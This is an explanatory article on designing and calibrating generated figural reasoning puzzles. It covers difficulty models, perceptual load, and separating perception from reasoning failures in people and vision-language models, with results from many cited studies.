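The number of rules is the most common difficulty setting. In *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package*, Blum and Holling (2018) gave 307 people 23 items from their free generator, each with up to four rules. Items with more rules had fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.60) and took longer (0.83), so the number of rules predicted time better than accuracy.

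The type of rule also affects difficulty. According to *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, logical rules, such as keeping only the shapes that two cells share, are probably harder than changes in size or shape, and rules that run diagonally may be harder than rules along a row. A three-by-three grid isn't necessarily harder than a two-by-two one. In Blum and Holling's items, turning the main shape 90 degrees counterclockwise added almost twice as much difficulty as turning it 90 degrees clockwise, so a generator that counted each as "one rotation" would give the same difficulty rating to items that aren't equally hard.

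Designers usually adjust the difficulty of folding and rotation puzzles by changing the number of steps, since a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. If a solver gets each fold right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, the success rate is 90% with one fold and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with five. But a fold that doesn't cover the punched spot adds no hole, so an item with five folds can be easier than one with three. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* argues that each type of item needs its own account of difficulty, so a designer can't assume that results for matrix puzzles also apply to folding.

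Memory load is harder to turn into a setting because it depends on how people solve the puzzle. The best-known account of this comes from Carpenter, Just and Shell's 1990 study of Raven's Advanced test.

### The working-memory account

Carpenter and colleagues divided the work into two processes. In correspondence finding, the solver compares cells to see which parts belong together and what rule connects them. In goal management, the solver keeps track of which rules they have found and which remain. In the matrix whose answer was five black squares, a solver who has worked out that the missing shape is a square has to remember this while counting shapes, and then remember both "square" and "five" while checking the colour.

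The order in which people try rules also makes some puzzles harder. Carpenter and colleagues proposed that solvers try simple rules first and move on to complex ones only when the simple ones fail. A distribution of three therefore takes more work than a progression, because the solver has to test and reject the progression first. Carpenter and colleagues supported this account with eye tracking, experiments and a computer simulation, and concluded that differences in working memory might be the main reason some people do better on puzzles with many rules.

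In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson (2004) turned the idea into a number by giving each rule a level and adding up each item's levels. If, for illustration, a constant rule counts as 1, a progression as 2 and a distribution of three as 3, the example matrix has a memory load of 6. An item with three constant rules would have a load of only 3, although it has the same number of rules. On Raven's Advanced test, this measure predicted difficulty about as well as counting the rules and rating how abstract they were, with fits of 0.81 and 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

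Later evidence for the role of memory is mixed. If extra rules make puzzles hard mainly by filling up memory, people with better memories should have their biggest advantage on items with many rules. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (Preuß and Preckel, 2025) reviews several studies that did not consistently find this. It also cites evidence that memory matters more when people learn the rules before the test, perhaps because finding the rules is then less of an obstacle. It is therefore reasonable to build memory load into a generator, but a designer still has to check that it predicts errors.

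### Predicting the difficulty of a new item

Psychologists usually do this with the linear logistic test model (LLTM), a statistical formula that Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973. It puts a person's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards 0% as difficulty increases. The item's difficulty is a weighted sum of its features:

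difficulty = starting value + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A designer estimates the weights from a pilot, in which people try items that combine the features in different ways. The weights below are invented to show the calculation:

| Feature | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 |
| Each rule, not counting constant ones | +0.8 |
| Extra for each distribution of three | +0.5 |
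| Extra for each XOR rule | +1.2 |

The example matrix has a progression, a distribution of three and a constant rule, so its difficulty is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1. Suppose the generator adds a pattern of lines that follows an XOR rule, where the third cell keeps only the lines that appear in exactly one of the first two. Nobody has tried the new item, but the formula gives it a difficulty of 0.1 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.1. A person with an ability of 0 should have a 48% chance of solving the original item and an 11% chance of solving the new one. For a person with an ability of 1, the chances should be 71% and 25%.

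Under the LLTM, each feature adds a fixed amount of difficulty, whatever else is in the item. Carpenter and colleagues' account seems to imply that the chances of handling each part should multiply instead, since a solver who misses any one rule can't work out the full answer. Preuß and Preckel compared the two versions on four-by-four matrices, using data from 633 people, mostly from schools and clubs for the gifted. The additive formula explained 83% of the variation in difficulty, and the multiplicative one only 49%. One possible reason is that people who miss a rule can still use the others to eliminate answer options. Preuß and Preckel also acknowledge that their method for estimating the multiplicative version may be less stable.

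### How much do the features explain?

A formula that explains 0% of the variation is no better than giving every item the average difficulty, and one that explains 100% gets every item exactly right. The results for people vary a lot:

| Study | Items | Difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hornke and Habon, matrices assembled by hand | 648 | about 40% |
| Embretson, generated matrices | 36 | about 59% |
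| Blum and Holling, generated two-by-two matrices | 23 | 55% |
| Preuß and Preckel, four-by-four matrices | 18 | 83% |
| Mental rotation items cited by Blum and Holling | 200 | about 88% |

The 83% is less impressive than it looks because Preuß and Preckel estimated weights for nine features from only 18 items. A formula with that many weights can fit a small set of items closely even if some of the weights are wrong. The weights also worked well for a separate group of people, but that group took the same items, so a designer would still need to test the formula on new items before using it to predict their difficulty. The mental rotation result is more convincing because it comes from 200 items.

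Embretson made 30 templates, drew five items with different shapes from each, and later analysed 90 of these items. On a fit index where 0 means treating all items as equally difficult and 1 means estimating each item's difficulty separately, predicting difficulty from the features scored about 0.74, while estimating one difficulty per template scored 0.94. So the shapes made little difference, but the templates differed in ways that the list of features didn't capture. A designer who can't find a good formula could therefore pilot a few items from each template and use their average difficulty for the rest.

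In Embretson's fitted formula, each extra rule added about 0.7 to an item's difficulty. Making the matches between figures less direct, such as by leaving an element out of one cell, added about 0.8. Merging two shapes into one lowered the predicted difficulty by about 0.7, which is odd, because merged shapes should be harder to tell apart. But Embretson had not varied merging separately from the template, so the drop may reflect some other feature of those templates.

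The hardest puzzles in ordinary tests tend to have more figures, more rules, more complex rules and more confusing pictures together, so nobody can tell which of these matters most. In *Complexity of geometric inductive reasoning tasks*, Primi (2002) made two matrix tests that varied the four independently. The way the picture was organised had the strongest effect on difficulty, followed by the number of figures and rules.

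This seems to contradict Embretson, who found that rules mattered much more than the picture, including in a follow-up study of 64 items that varied the picture separately. Primi and Embretson probably changed different things. As Yang and colleagues explain, Primi's difficult pictures lead people to group the wrong parts together, while Embretson's follow-up changed how the shapes were arranged and whether they were merged. That can't be the whole explanation, because Preuß and Preckel found that overlapping and merged shapes added more difficulty than any rule did. But their participants had studied all the rules in advance, which may have made the rules easier and left the picture as the main source of difficulty. Either way, a designer can't assume that most of an item's difficulty comes from its rules.

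### Matching the difficulty of Raven's test

The Sandia matrices are the clearest evidence that a generator can match a published test when people solve the puzzles. Laura Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, wanted far more puzzles for experiments than Raven's tests contain. They analysed the relations in Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, wrote a program that recombines them, and published the results in 2010.

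Each three-by-three item the program makes is either a transformation item or a logic item. In a transformation item, one or more attributes (shape, shading, orientation, size and number) change step by step across the grid. They can change in different directions, such as shading along the rows and size down the columns. In a logic item, overlaid figures follow rules such as addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. The program creates wrong options using several methods common in Raven's test, including copying a cell from the grid, changing the right answer or another wrong option, and mixing features from different cells.

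Matzen's team generated 840 items and compared people's results on them with results on Raven's originals. According to Yang and colleagues, the two sets were generally very similar in difficulty. The generated items covered the range of difficulty in Raven's test and extended beyond it. The number of rules, their directions and the kind of item affected difficulty the most.

Generated puzzles that match the difficulty range of Raven's test are useful to an experimenter who needs a steady supply of easy, medium and hard items. The match doesn't mean that each generated item has an exact equivalent in Raven's test, and the evidence for it comes only from human test-takers.

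### Does a setting that works for people work for models?

Puzzles that are harder for people may not be harder for models. A model that writes out its reasoning can note each rule as it finds it, so memory load may matter less for it than for a person. A model may also fail an easy item because it misreads a shape that any person would recognise.

*PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between intended difficulty and models' accuracy. Its program builds a solid object from stacked layers and asks one of three questions: which option shows the object rotated, which shows it from above, or which piece would combine with it to make a cube. There are four options, so guessing scores 25%. In the easy version, the wrong options come from unrelated objects. In the hard version, the program makes them by moving one corner of the original object.

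Sixteen people scored 97.1% on easy questions and 94.2% on hard ones. Of the 14 models, eight did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 19.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the pattern still needs explaining, because GPT-4o's eight-point rise is far too large to be chance when each model answered 3,600 questions at each level. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack genuine spatial understanding. That could explain why scores didn't fall as the questions got harder, but not why they rose.

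A more likely cause is the same flaw RAVEN had. Each wrong option in the hard version changes one corner of the right answer, so the right answer is usually the one most like the rest. A model that tended to pick the odd one out would score below chance, as Qwen3-VL-8B did. GPT-4o's score rose most on views from above, from 35.7% to 57.3%, where all the options share one viewpoint and so are easy to compare. On rotation, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models all did worse on the hard version, as intended. Li and colleagues report no test with the options alone, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

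The setting did work when the models had help. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the object from its picture, and a program then drew the view that the question asked for, so the model only had to choose the matching option. With this help, all 14 models did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 97.4% and 87.6%. But the setting then changes how hard it is to tell similar pictures apart, not how much reasoning the question needs. The number of corners is closer to a true complexity setting. With the same help, two InternVL models tended to do worse as the objects gained corners.

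### Floor and ceiling effects

A setting can also change a puzzle's difficulty without visibly affecting the scores. One cause is a floor effect, which Yuan and colleagues suspected in GPT-4.1's VisFactor scores. The opposite is a ceiling effect, when a test is so easy for the test taker that making it harder barely lowers the score.

The invented weights can show how large these effects are. Suppose the two matrix items above, with difficulties of 0.1 and 2.1, each have eight answer options. A solver who can't work out the answer guesses, and is right an eighth of the time:

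| Ability | Original item | With the XOR rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16% | 13% | 3 points |
| 0 | 54% | 22% | 32 points |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The extra rule adds 2.0 to the difficulty in every row. But with 100 independent items at each level, the difference for the weakest solver would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a tester would probably conclude that the setting had no effect.

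Puzzles can be too hard for people as well. Yang and colleagues describe a trial of 18 items from PGM, DeepMind's large collection of generated matrices. People who had never seen such puzzles often failed almost all of them, while experienced people scored up to 80%. A designer who tested PGM only on beginners would learn almost nothing about how its settings affect difficulty.

Some scores in PURESPACE were too close to 100% to show clearly how much harder the hard questions were. People scored only three points lower on the hard questions, but their error rate doubled, from 2.9% to 5.8%. Li and colleagues also trained small networks on one task each. The network for views from above scored 99.8% on both easy and hard questions, too high to reveal a difference in difficulty. The rotation network scored 96.6% on easy questions and 85.0% on hard ones.

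A designer can lower the floor by asking for typed answers, which are hard to guess, and avoid the ceiling by adding harder levels. It also helps to compare results on the scale of ability and difficulty instead of in percentage points, because a drop from 99% to 95% can reflect as large a change in difficulty as a drop from 48% to 11%.

### How to check a complexity level

A designer could check a complexity level like this:

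1. Choose a few features and combine them in as many ways as possible. If only the three-rule items contain XOR, for example, nobody can tell whether XOR or the number of rules makes them hard. Ten templates for each feature is a sensible minimum.
2. Pilot several items from each template on people and on several models, some weak and some strong. With 100 people per item, the estimated difficulty of an item that half of them solve has a margin of error of about 0.4, or half the invented weight for one rule.
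3. Look for scores near chance or near 100%. If a model is at the floor or ceiling on every level, its results can't show whether the setting works.
4. Fit the curve to the people's answers, and fit it separately for each model. A model can answer hundreds of items, so one model's results can be enough to estimate the weights.
5. Drop features that don't predict errors, and fit the curve again.
6. Use the remaining features to predict the difficulty of templates that were not part of the fit, and then test those templates.

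Step 5 needs more than one sample. In an earlier study of similar puzzles made by hand, rotating a small trapezium was among the hardest rules, with weights between 1.3 and 1.6. When Blum and Holling tested their generated versions, the weights were between −0.3 and 0.4, and one kind of rotation seemed to make items easier. They considered an extra line in the new figures and the change from paper to online testing as possible causes, but neither explained why only this rule had changed while the other weights stayed fairly stable. A designer could keep the trapezium for variety, but shouldn't count its rotation towards the complexity level.

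The difficulty weights fitted for people may also differ from those fitted for models. If an extra rule makes items harder for people but not for a particular model, "level 3" describes human difficulty, and the designer should label it that way. Averaging the two sets of weights would produce a level that predicts errors poorly for both.

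## How can pictures stay easy to see while the reasoning gets harder?

The main method is to apply new rules to shapes already in the picture. A single triangle can change in size and shading at the same time, so an item can go from one rule to three without gaining any shapes. Perceptual load, the work of picking out the relevant shapes and properties, still rises because the solver has more properties to read, but it stays much lower than if every rule had a new shape.

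### Why harder items tend to be crowded

Adding a rule to a puzzle often gives the viewer more to look at. Yang and colleagues describe three ways that Hornke and Habon's 1986 procedure combines rules. Separation gives each rule its own shape, integration applies the rules to different attributes of one shape, and embedding applies them to different parts of one shape. An item with three rules needs at least three shapes per cell with separation, or 24 across the eight visible cells, but can use one shape per cell with integration, or eight in total.

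Items in PGM, DeepMind's collection of generated matrices, can get crowded. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) reports that a PGM cell can hold up to 16 objects and a complete grid up to 144. Each cell is 80 pixels wide, so nine shapes in three rows of three get about 27 pixels each, less than the width of one 32-pixel patch in OpenAI's calculator. PGM also has ten sizes of shape. If they were evenly spaced up to 27 pixels, neighbouring sizes would differ by less than 3 pixels. Enlarging the image can give a model more patches, but it leaves the ratios between sizes unchanged.

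Too many objects can make a puzzle unworkable for a network, whatever the rules are. Mondal and colleagues tried to train OCRA, an earlier network that compares pairs of objects, on PGM. OCRA had done well on puzzles with at most six objects, but PGM's 144 objects make about 20,000 pairs, and it ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Their own network uses memory more efficiently and got 91.5% of PGM's standard test right, so a network can handle this many objects if it trains on enough of these puzzles.

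Small differences between shapes seem to cause errors too. The best network that Barrett and colleagues trained in 2018 got 80.1% of items right when a rule governed the number of shapes, but only 26.4% when it governed their size. They concluded that the network had trouble detecting fine differences in size. Part of the gap may come from the rules, since PGM applies AND, OR and XOR to size but not to number. Still, a designer who saw only the 26.4% could easily conclude that the network reasoned poorly when it had actually failed to detect the size differences.

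### What crowded pictures do to people

People also do worse when the parts of a puzzle are hard to tell apart. Meo, Roberts and Marucci (2007), in *Element salience as a predictor of item difficulty for Raven's Progressive Matrices*, compared Raven's own puzzles with three new sets:

| Set | Familiar parts? | Overlapping parts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European letters | yes | no | easiest |
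| Invented letters | no | no | in between |
| Overlapping European letters | yes | yes | in between |
| Raven's originals | often not | often | hardest |

Either problem made the puzzles harder, and puzzles that often had both were the hardest. Meo and colleagues suggest that hard-to-identify parts can add to the load on working memory, but that skill at identifying them may have little to do with how much a person can remember. If so, a crowded matrix test partly measures a skill its designer may not have meant to test.

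Puzzles with more complex pictures also took longer to answer, on average, in de Winter, Dodou and Eisma's *Responses to Raven matrices*, in which 159 people took 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced test. One measure of complexity was edge density, roughly how much of a picture consists of edges. A program can calculate this for every item it draws.

A greater concern is that changing the picture may change what the test measures. Suppose Anna solves nine of ten sparse items and four of ten crowded ones, while Ben solves six sparse items and seven crowded ones. Both score 13 out of 20, but Anna would score higher if all the items were sparse, and Ben would if they were all crowded. A single score can't describe both people's performance because the test measures more than one ability. Psychologists call this a problem of dimensionality.

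In a 2005 study, Martin Arendasy and Markus Sommer examined how perceptual changes affect the dimensionality of generated matrices. The blog post *clinical interpreation of figural gf* (2005) summarises their framework, which describes a matrix by its number of elements, number of rules, type of rules and perceptual organization. Perceptual organization covers what the elements look like and how the eye groups them, for example by closeness or similarity. Researchers had studied it the least of the four.

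Yang and colleagues' generator, GeomGen, limits how much can change at once. In one kind of item, the shapes change in appearance but keep their number and positions, and in another, the number and positions change but the appearance doesn't. The type of shape stays the same in both, which helps people see which shapes correspond. If squares could turn into circles while moving, a solver would first have to work out which circle used to be which square.

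### Drawing rules

These findings, along with tests of vision-language models, suggest some rules for drawing items. Several are based on *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025), which used computer-drawn chess and poker scenes and changed one or two visual properties at a time while keeping the others fixed. It examined GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout most closely. Newer models can probably handle harder pictures, but keeping pictures easy to see takes a designer little effort.

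- Use few shapes and make them large. GPT-4.1 counted chess pieces very accurately up to five, but tended to overestimate larger numbers. Identifying pieces also became harder as the camera moved away.
- Space attribute values widely. When Barrett and colleagues prepared sample items for people to read, they cut PGM's ten sizes and ten greys to four clearly distinct values of each. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), ten evenly spaced greys are about 28 steps apart, while four are 85 apart.
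- Keep strong contrast with the background. A light grey shape may be easy to tell from a black one but hard to see on white paper. Greys of 0, 90 and 180 are well separated from each other and from a white background, and a black outline makes the lightest shape easier still to see.
- Don't let shapes overlap. Both models undercounted playing cards that overlapped from side to side, and overlap made the letters in Meo and colleagues' puzzles harder for people.
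- Keep irrelevant attributes constant. When Barrett and colleagues stopped them from varying at random, their network's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.3%. Random variation also made Wang and Su's items much harder for people. A designer who wants to test whether a solver can ignore distractions can make this a separate setting.
- Check the image at the size the model receives. In Anthropic's resizing example, a line 4 pixels thick would become about 3. Shrinking can also blur edges, and both models counted too many objects in blurred scenes. It is safer to draw the image small enough that the software leaves it alone. A grid 960 pixels wide has cells of 320 pixels, or ten of OpenAI's patches, so a shape 160 pixels wide covers five.
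- Set a picture budget and keep to it at every complexity level. The budget could allow one shape per cell, three sizes, three greys and a fixed range of edge density. The program should reject any item outside it.

IMak, Blum and Holling's generator, keeps the amount of visual detail nearly fixed. Its items use the same three parts: a main shape containing a bent line, a trapezium, and a dot. The rules turn, move, reflect or remove these parts but never change their sizes. People still found items with more rules harder, so a designer can make puzzles harder without adding shapes. But IMak was made for people, and its dot could be too small for a model to locate reliably unless the designer enlarges it.

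### The same shapes with one rule and with three

Here is a pair of items with one shape per cell. In the first, every shape is medium-sized and dark grey, and the only rule is that each row contains a circle, a square and a triangle:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | circle | square | triangle |
| Middle | square | triangle | circle |
| Bottom | triangle | circle | ? |

The answer is a medium dark grey square. The second item has the same shapes in the same cells, but size and shading now follow rules too:

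| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | small light grey circle | medium dark grey square | large black triangle |
| Middle | small black square | medium light grey triangle | large dark grey circle |
| Bottom | small dark grey triangle | medium black circle | ? |

The shapes get larger along each row, so the missing shape is large. Each row also has one light grey, one dark grey and one black shape, so the missing one is light grey. The answer is a large light grey square. Both versions also use the same answer format, in which the solver types a shape, size and shading.

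The checker described earlier would find several size rules that fit the second item. The sizes in each row could be a progression or a distribution of three, and size is constant within each column. All of these rules give a large shape, so the item has only one answer.

Putting several rules on one shape probably adds little difficulty of its own. Preuß and Preckel weighted this feature separately in their additive formula, where it was among the features that added the least difficulty. It ranked much higher in their multiplicative formula, which was less accurate.

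The two pictures are equally crowded, but the second requires the solver to read more properties. The first item has one changing property in each of eight cells, so it takes eight correct readings. The second has three per cell, so it takes 24. Suppose a model reasons perfectly but reads each property correctly only 99% of the time, and any misreading makes its answer wrong. It will solve 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of one-rule items and 0.99²⁴ ≈ 79% of three-rule items. A tester might blame the 13-point drop on reasoning even though reading errors caused all of it.

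This calculation is pessimistic because a solver can often spot a misread cell when it breaks the pattern, but it still shows how clear the pictures need to be. If the model reads each property correctly 99.9% of the time, the two scores are about 99% and 98%.

The tester can match the two items more closely by using the second picture for both. One item asks only for the shape of the missing figure, while the other asks for its shape, size and shading. The images are then identical, but the full answer requires more rules. It also requires the model to read more properties, so the tester may want to check separately whether the model saw them correctly.

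Simple pictures limit variety. In this design, shape can be constant or follow a distribution of three, and size and shading can each be constant, follow a progression or follow a distribution of three. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 templates, or 17 without the one in which nothing changes. At the within-template correlation of 0.2 used earlier, items from these templates can't give more information than 17/0.2 = 85 independent items, however many are generated. The interval at 50% correct would then be at least plus or minus 11 percentage points. Adding orientation, with the same three possibilities as size, would raise the number of templates to 53 and narrow the interval to about 6 points, but the designer would need shapes that look different when turned, which rules out circles.

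### When a picture becomes a list of words

Another drawback of simple shapes is that they are easy to name. The second item above is already written out in words, and a model that converts the picture into the same table can solve the rest as a text problem. This may be fine for a matrix puzzle, where the tester mainly wants to know whether the model can find the rules. It matters more for a rotation puzzle, because a model that describes a block figure as "two right, two back, two up" can calculate the turned position from that description without using anything like a mental image.

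Names may explain part of the human results too. The letters in Meo and colleagues' easiest set were familiar as well as easy to see, so people could remember "A, then B" instead of a pattern of lines. In *A comparison between element salience versus context as item difficulty factors*, people did best on coloured versions of Raven's puzzles that showed realistic things in familiar settings. Such pictures are easy to see and talk about, so it is hard to know which helped.

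Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of names on models with a picture-number task from VisFactor. The model sees a set of pictures, each paired with a number, and then has to give the number that belongs to a particular picture. The usual pictures show things like a chair or a fish. Yuan and colleagues also made a version with abstract patterns of lines on a three-by-three grid, and gave both versions to three models:

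| Model and pictures | 10 pairs | 20 pairs | 40 pairs | 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, nameable | 90.5% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4.1, line patterns | 78.6% | 57.1% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nameable | 97.6% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, line patterns | 73.8% | 45.2% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, nameable | 97.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, line patterns | 83.3% | 47.6% | 2.4% | 7.1% |

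They concluded that models remember concepts they can put into words, such as "fish", instead of the visual pattern. To check that the line patterns weren't hard merely for being unusual, they also tried strange but nameable pictures, such as the horse on the moon, and accuracy stayed high.

Another possible explanation is that the line patterns are harder to tell apart than pictures of, say, a chair and a fish. The patterns all use the same small grid, so a set of 80 probably includes many that look alike. Accuracy would then fall as the set grew, even for a model that didn't depend on words. One of Yuan and colleagues' results supports this. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0% with 20 abstract shapes from a different memory test, almost the same as its 83.3% with nameable pictures. The other two models did much worse with the abstract shapes, so they may have depended more on names.

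These models are all from 2025, and GPT-5.5 seems to recognize line patterns much better than they do. It scored 98.8% even on the hard version of the pattern-finding test that the line patterns came from, and 100% on the generated picture-number tests with ordinary pictures. But Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the line-pattern experiment with it, so it is unclear whether it still relies on names.

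Newer models still have trouble with some simple comparisons. On a test of recognising identical pictures, which gave credit only when every question in a group was answered correctly, GPT-5.5 scored 39.6% and students scored 91.7%. Yuan and colleagues found that models did best on this test when the pictures were easy to describe and failed on complicated patterns that were hard to put into words.

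Reasoning in words can also make a visual task harder. In a VisFactor test of copying a path onto a grid, students said they judged directly where the path would end. Models that reasoned in text followed the path one step at a time and made mistakes. This weakness has since shrunk. GPT-5.5 scored 90.6% on the published version of the test, compared with zero for GPT-4.1.

A designer can measure the effect of shape names by making two versions of each item from the same template, one with circles and squares and one with invented shapes. The invented shapes have to be large and clearly different from each other, or a lower score could come from trouble telling them apart. If the scores are similar, the model probably doesn't depend on names. If the score is lower with invented shapes, the designer should first check whether the model can distinguish them.

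### Should a test include the difficulty of seeing?

Some researchers, however, consider seeing part of the ability that a test should measure. Yuan and colleagues argue that people build complex visual understanding on basic skills, such as detecting lines and grouping parts, and that most benchmarks neglect these skills. A hidden figures test, for example, needs clutter because the task is to find a figure among other lines. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that weak basic vision could cause failures outside tests, such as in robots. A robot might reason well about a tidy diagram but fail to find a tool in a full drawer.

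Preuß and Preckel defend difficult pictures in matrix tests because overlapping and merged shapes help designers make very hard items, and some items with these shapes still fitted a single scale of ability. They don't expect such pictures to undermine a test's validity, although they accept that the pictures may draw on other abilities and change what the test measures.

Their evidence comes only from people. A single difficulty scale works when the items that are hard for one test-taker are also hard for the others, but people and models often find different items hard. In VisFactor, for example, students found following tangled lines about as hard as judging diagrams of overlapping circles, but GPT-5.5 scored 0% on the lines and 96.7% on the diagrams. If a matrix test mixed rules with tangled lines, a model's total score could depend mostly on how many tangles the designer drew.

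The better approach depends on what the tester wants to claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find and combine rules should make the pictures as clear as possible. Someone choosing a model to read engineering drawings should keep the small details and crossing lines, because real drawings contain them. For a general test of spatial ability, it makes sense to include both kinds of item and report their scores separately.

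The easiest way to make the reasoning harder while keeping the pictures easy to see is to give the generator separate settings for reasoning and perceptual load, and to use every combination of the two. For example, if items have either one or three rules and either separate or overlapping shapes, there are four kinds of item. If overlap lowers a model's score about equally at both rule levels, the tester can describe the effects of overlap and rules separately. If overlap matters only with three rules, a single figure for either effect would be misleading.

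A clearer version of a Raven's puzzle is probably easier for people than the original, so a designer who simplifies the pictures for a model needs to test people on the simplified items too.

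## Did the model fail to see or fail to reason?

A wrong answer doesn't show why the model failed. In the matrix whose answer was five black squares, a model that answers four may have miscounted the circles in the previous cell, or it may have counted them correctly and missed the number rule. Clear drawings make miscounting rarer but don't rule it out. The difference matters when improving the model, because a larger image may fix a miscount but won't help with a missed rule.

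Researchers have four main ways to find out which happened. They can ask the model only what is in the picture, give it the same item as text, have it describe each image before solving the puzzle, or train a small program to read information from the model's internal activity.

### Asking only what is in the picture

This method is easy to use with generated puzzles, because the generator already has the table of values. The tester shows the model the picture, asks for the number, shape and colour in every cell, and compares the reply with the table.

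*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on SPaRC, a set of puzzles in which the solver draws a line through a grid from a start to an exit. Symbols on the grid add rules, such as dots the line must pass through and gaps it can't cross. The largest model, Qwen 3.5 397B, identified 87.3% of the rule symbols on average, but it recognised the exit only 48% of the time and gaps only 21%, usually mistaking them for ordinary path. It solved 14.4% of the puzzles.

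Across models and drawing styles, the share of puzzles a model solved correlated at 0.96 with the share of boards it read perfectly, but at only 0.51 with its average accuracy per symbol. One misread symbol can spoil a solution, so a tester should report how often the model reads the whole board correctly. As Kaesberg and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation doesn't prove that better reading caused the better scores, because a stronger model may be better at both reading and solving.

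A model that lists every cell correctly may still read the picture less carefully when it also has to solve the puzzle. It may also solve the puzzle despite failing questions about the picture. *Spatial-IQ*, by Rim, Long and Wong, generated about 80,000 stacks of blocks and split the task of counting the blocks into nine smaller ones, some about seeing and some about reasoning. The best models often counted correctly but failed the smaller tasks that were meant to support counting. They may have used a shortcut, or models may not need those steps to count.

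### Giving the model the same item as text

If a model solves an item as text but fails it as a picture, it can probably do the reasoning and has trouble with the image.

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, found large differences between models' accuracy with pictures and with coordinates. Each Sophon picture shows a pattern of blue dots and a red copy that the program has shifted, resized or rotated. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. On the simplest version, with all the dots along one line, LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model, chose the right direction 41% of the time from the picture and 85% of the time from a list of coordinates. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% from the picture and 100% from the coordinates.

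But the list also makes the reasoning easier. It gives the points of each colour in order, so if the program has only shifted the pattern, the first red point is the copy of the first blue one. If the red point is at 0.42 and the blue one is at 0.31, one subtraction shows that the red dots should move left. Someone looking at the picture has to compare two clouds of dots instead.

Text can make a task harder too. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print a puzzle made of coloured grids as rows of numbers, and point out that people find this version far harder than the picture. Their reasoning ability is the same in both cases, but the list of numbers breaks up shapes that are obvious on a grid, since two cells that touch vertically are a whole row apart in the text.

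A model's text score isn't an upper limit on what it could do with a perfectly clear picture. Kaesberg and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 397B the same SPaRC puzzles in three versions. It solved 14.4% from the original picture, 38.0% from text, and 48.4% from a picture with coordinates printed in the cells and words in place of the symbols. A tester who compared only the original picture with the text would have underestimated how much the drawing lowered the model's score.

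*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, uses these puzzles in Spatial-Gym. The model draws its line one step at a time, and a program offers it only legal moves. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of 500 puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received pictures.

The model received the pictures in addition to the text, so it still had all the information it needed to solve the puzzles. The pictures must have interfered somehow, and the researchers think the model had trouble connecting the two forms and finding its place on the grid. Poor vision can't explain why it also failed almost 90% of the puzzles from text alone. People solved 98% with pictures. The comparison covers only this one model, which solved about 51 puzzles from text alone and about 14 with pictures added.

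Several generations of models have done better on abstract reasoning puzzles presented as text than as images. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on the ConceptARC grid puzzles than the text-only GPT-4. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that the best models by then came close to people or beat them on text versions of these puzzles, but still did dramatically worse on images. With images, however, they were better at stating the intended rule than at applying it. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from models that had seen enough to find the rule but failed to produce the right grid.

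Ordinary image questions also need a control like the options-only test, to catch answers that a model can give without the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) tests models on the question alone, the question with its image, and the question with a verified caption. It treats the difference between the image and caption scores as the total loss from poor perception. With the question alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 44% of one set of physics problems right.

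### Describing each image before solving

Wang and colleagues wanted to separate seeing from reasoning without a perfect text version of the puzzle. In their two-stage method, a model first describes each image without seeing the others, so it can't compare them to find the rule. It then solves the puzzle using the descriptions and the original images.

They tried this on three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has small coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver works out which concept one group of drawings shares and another group lacks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

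| Puzzles | Model | Solved directly | Described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

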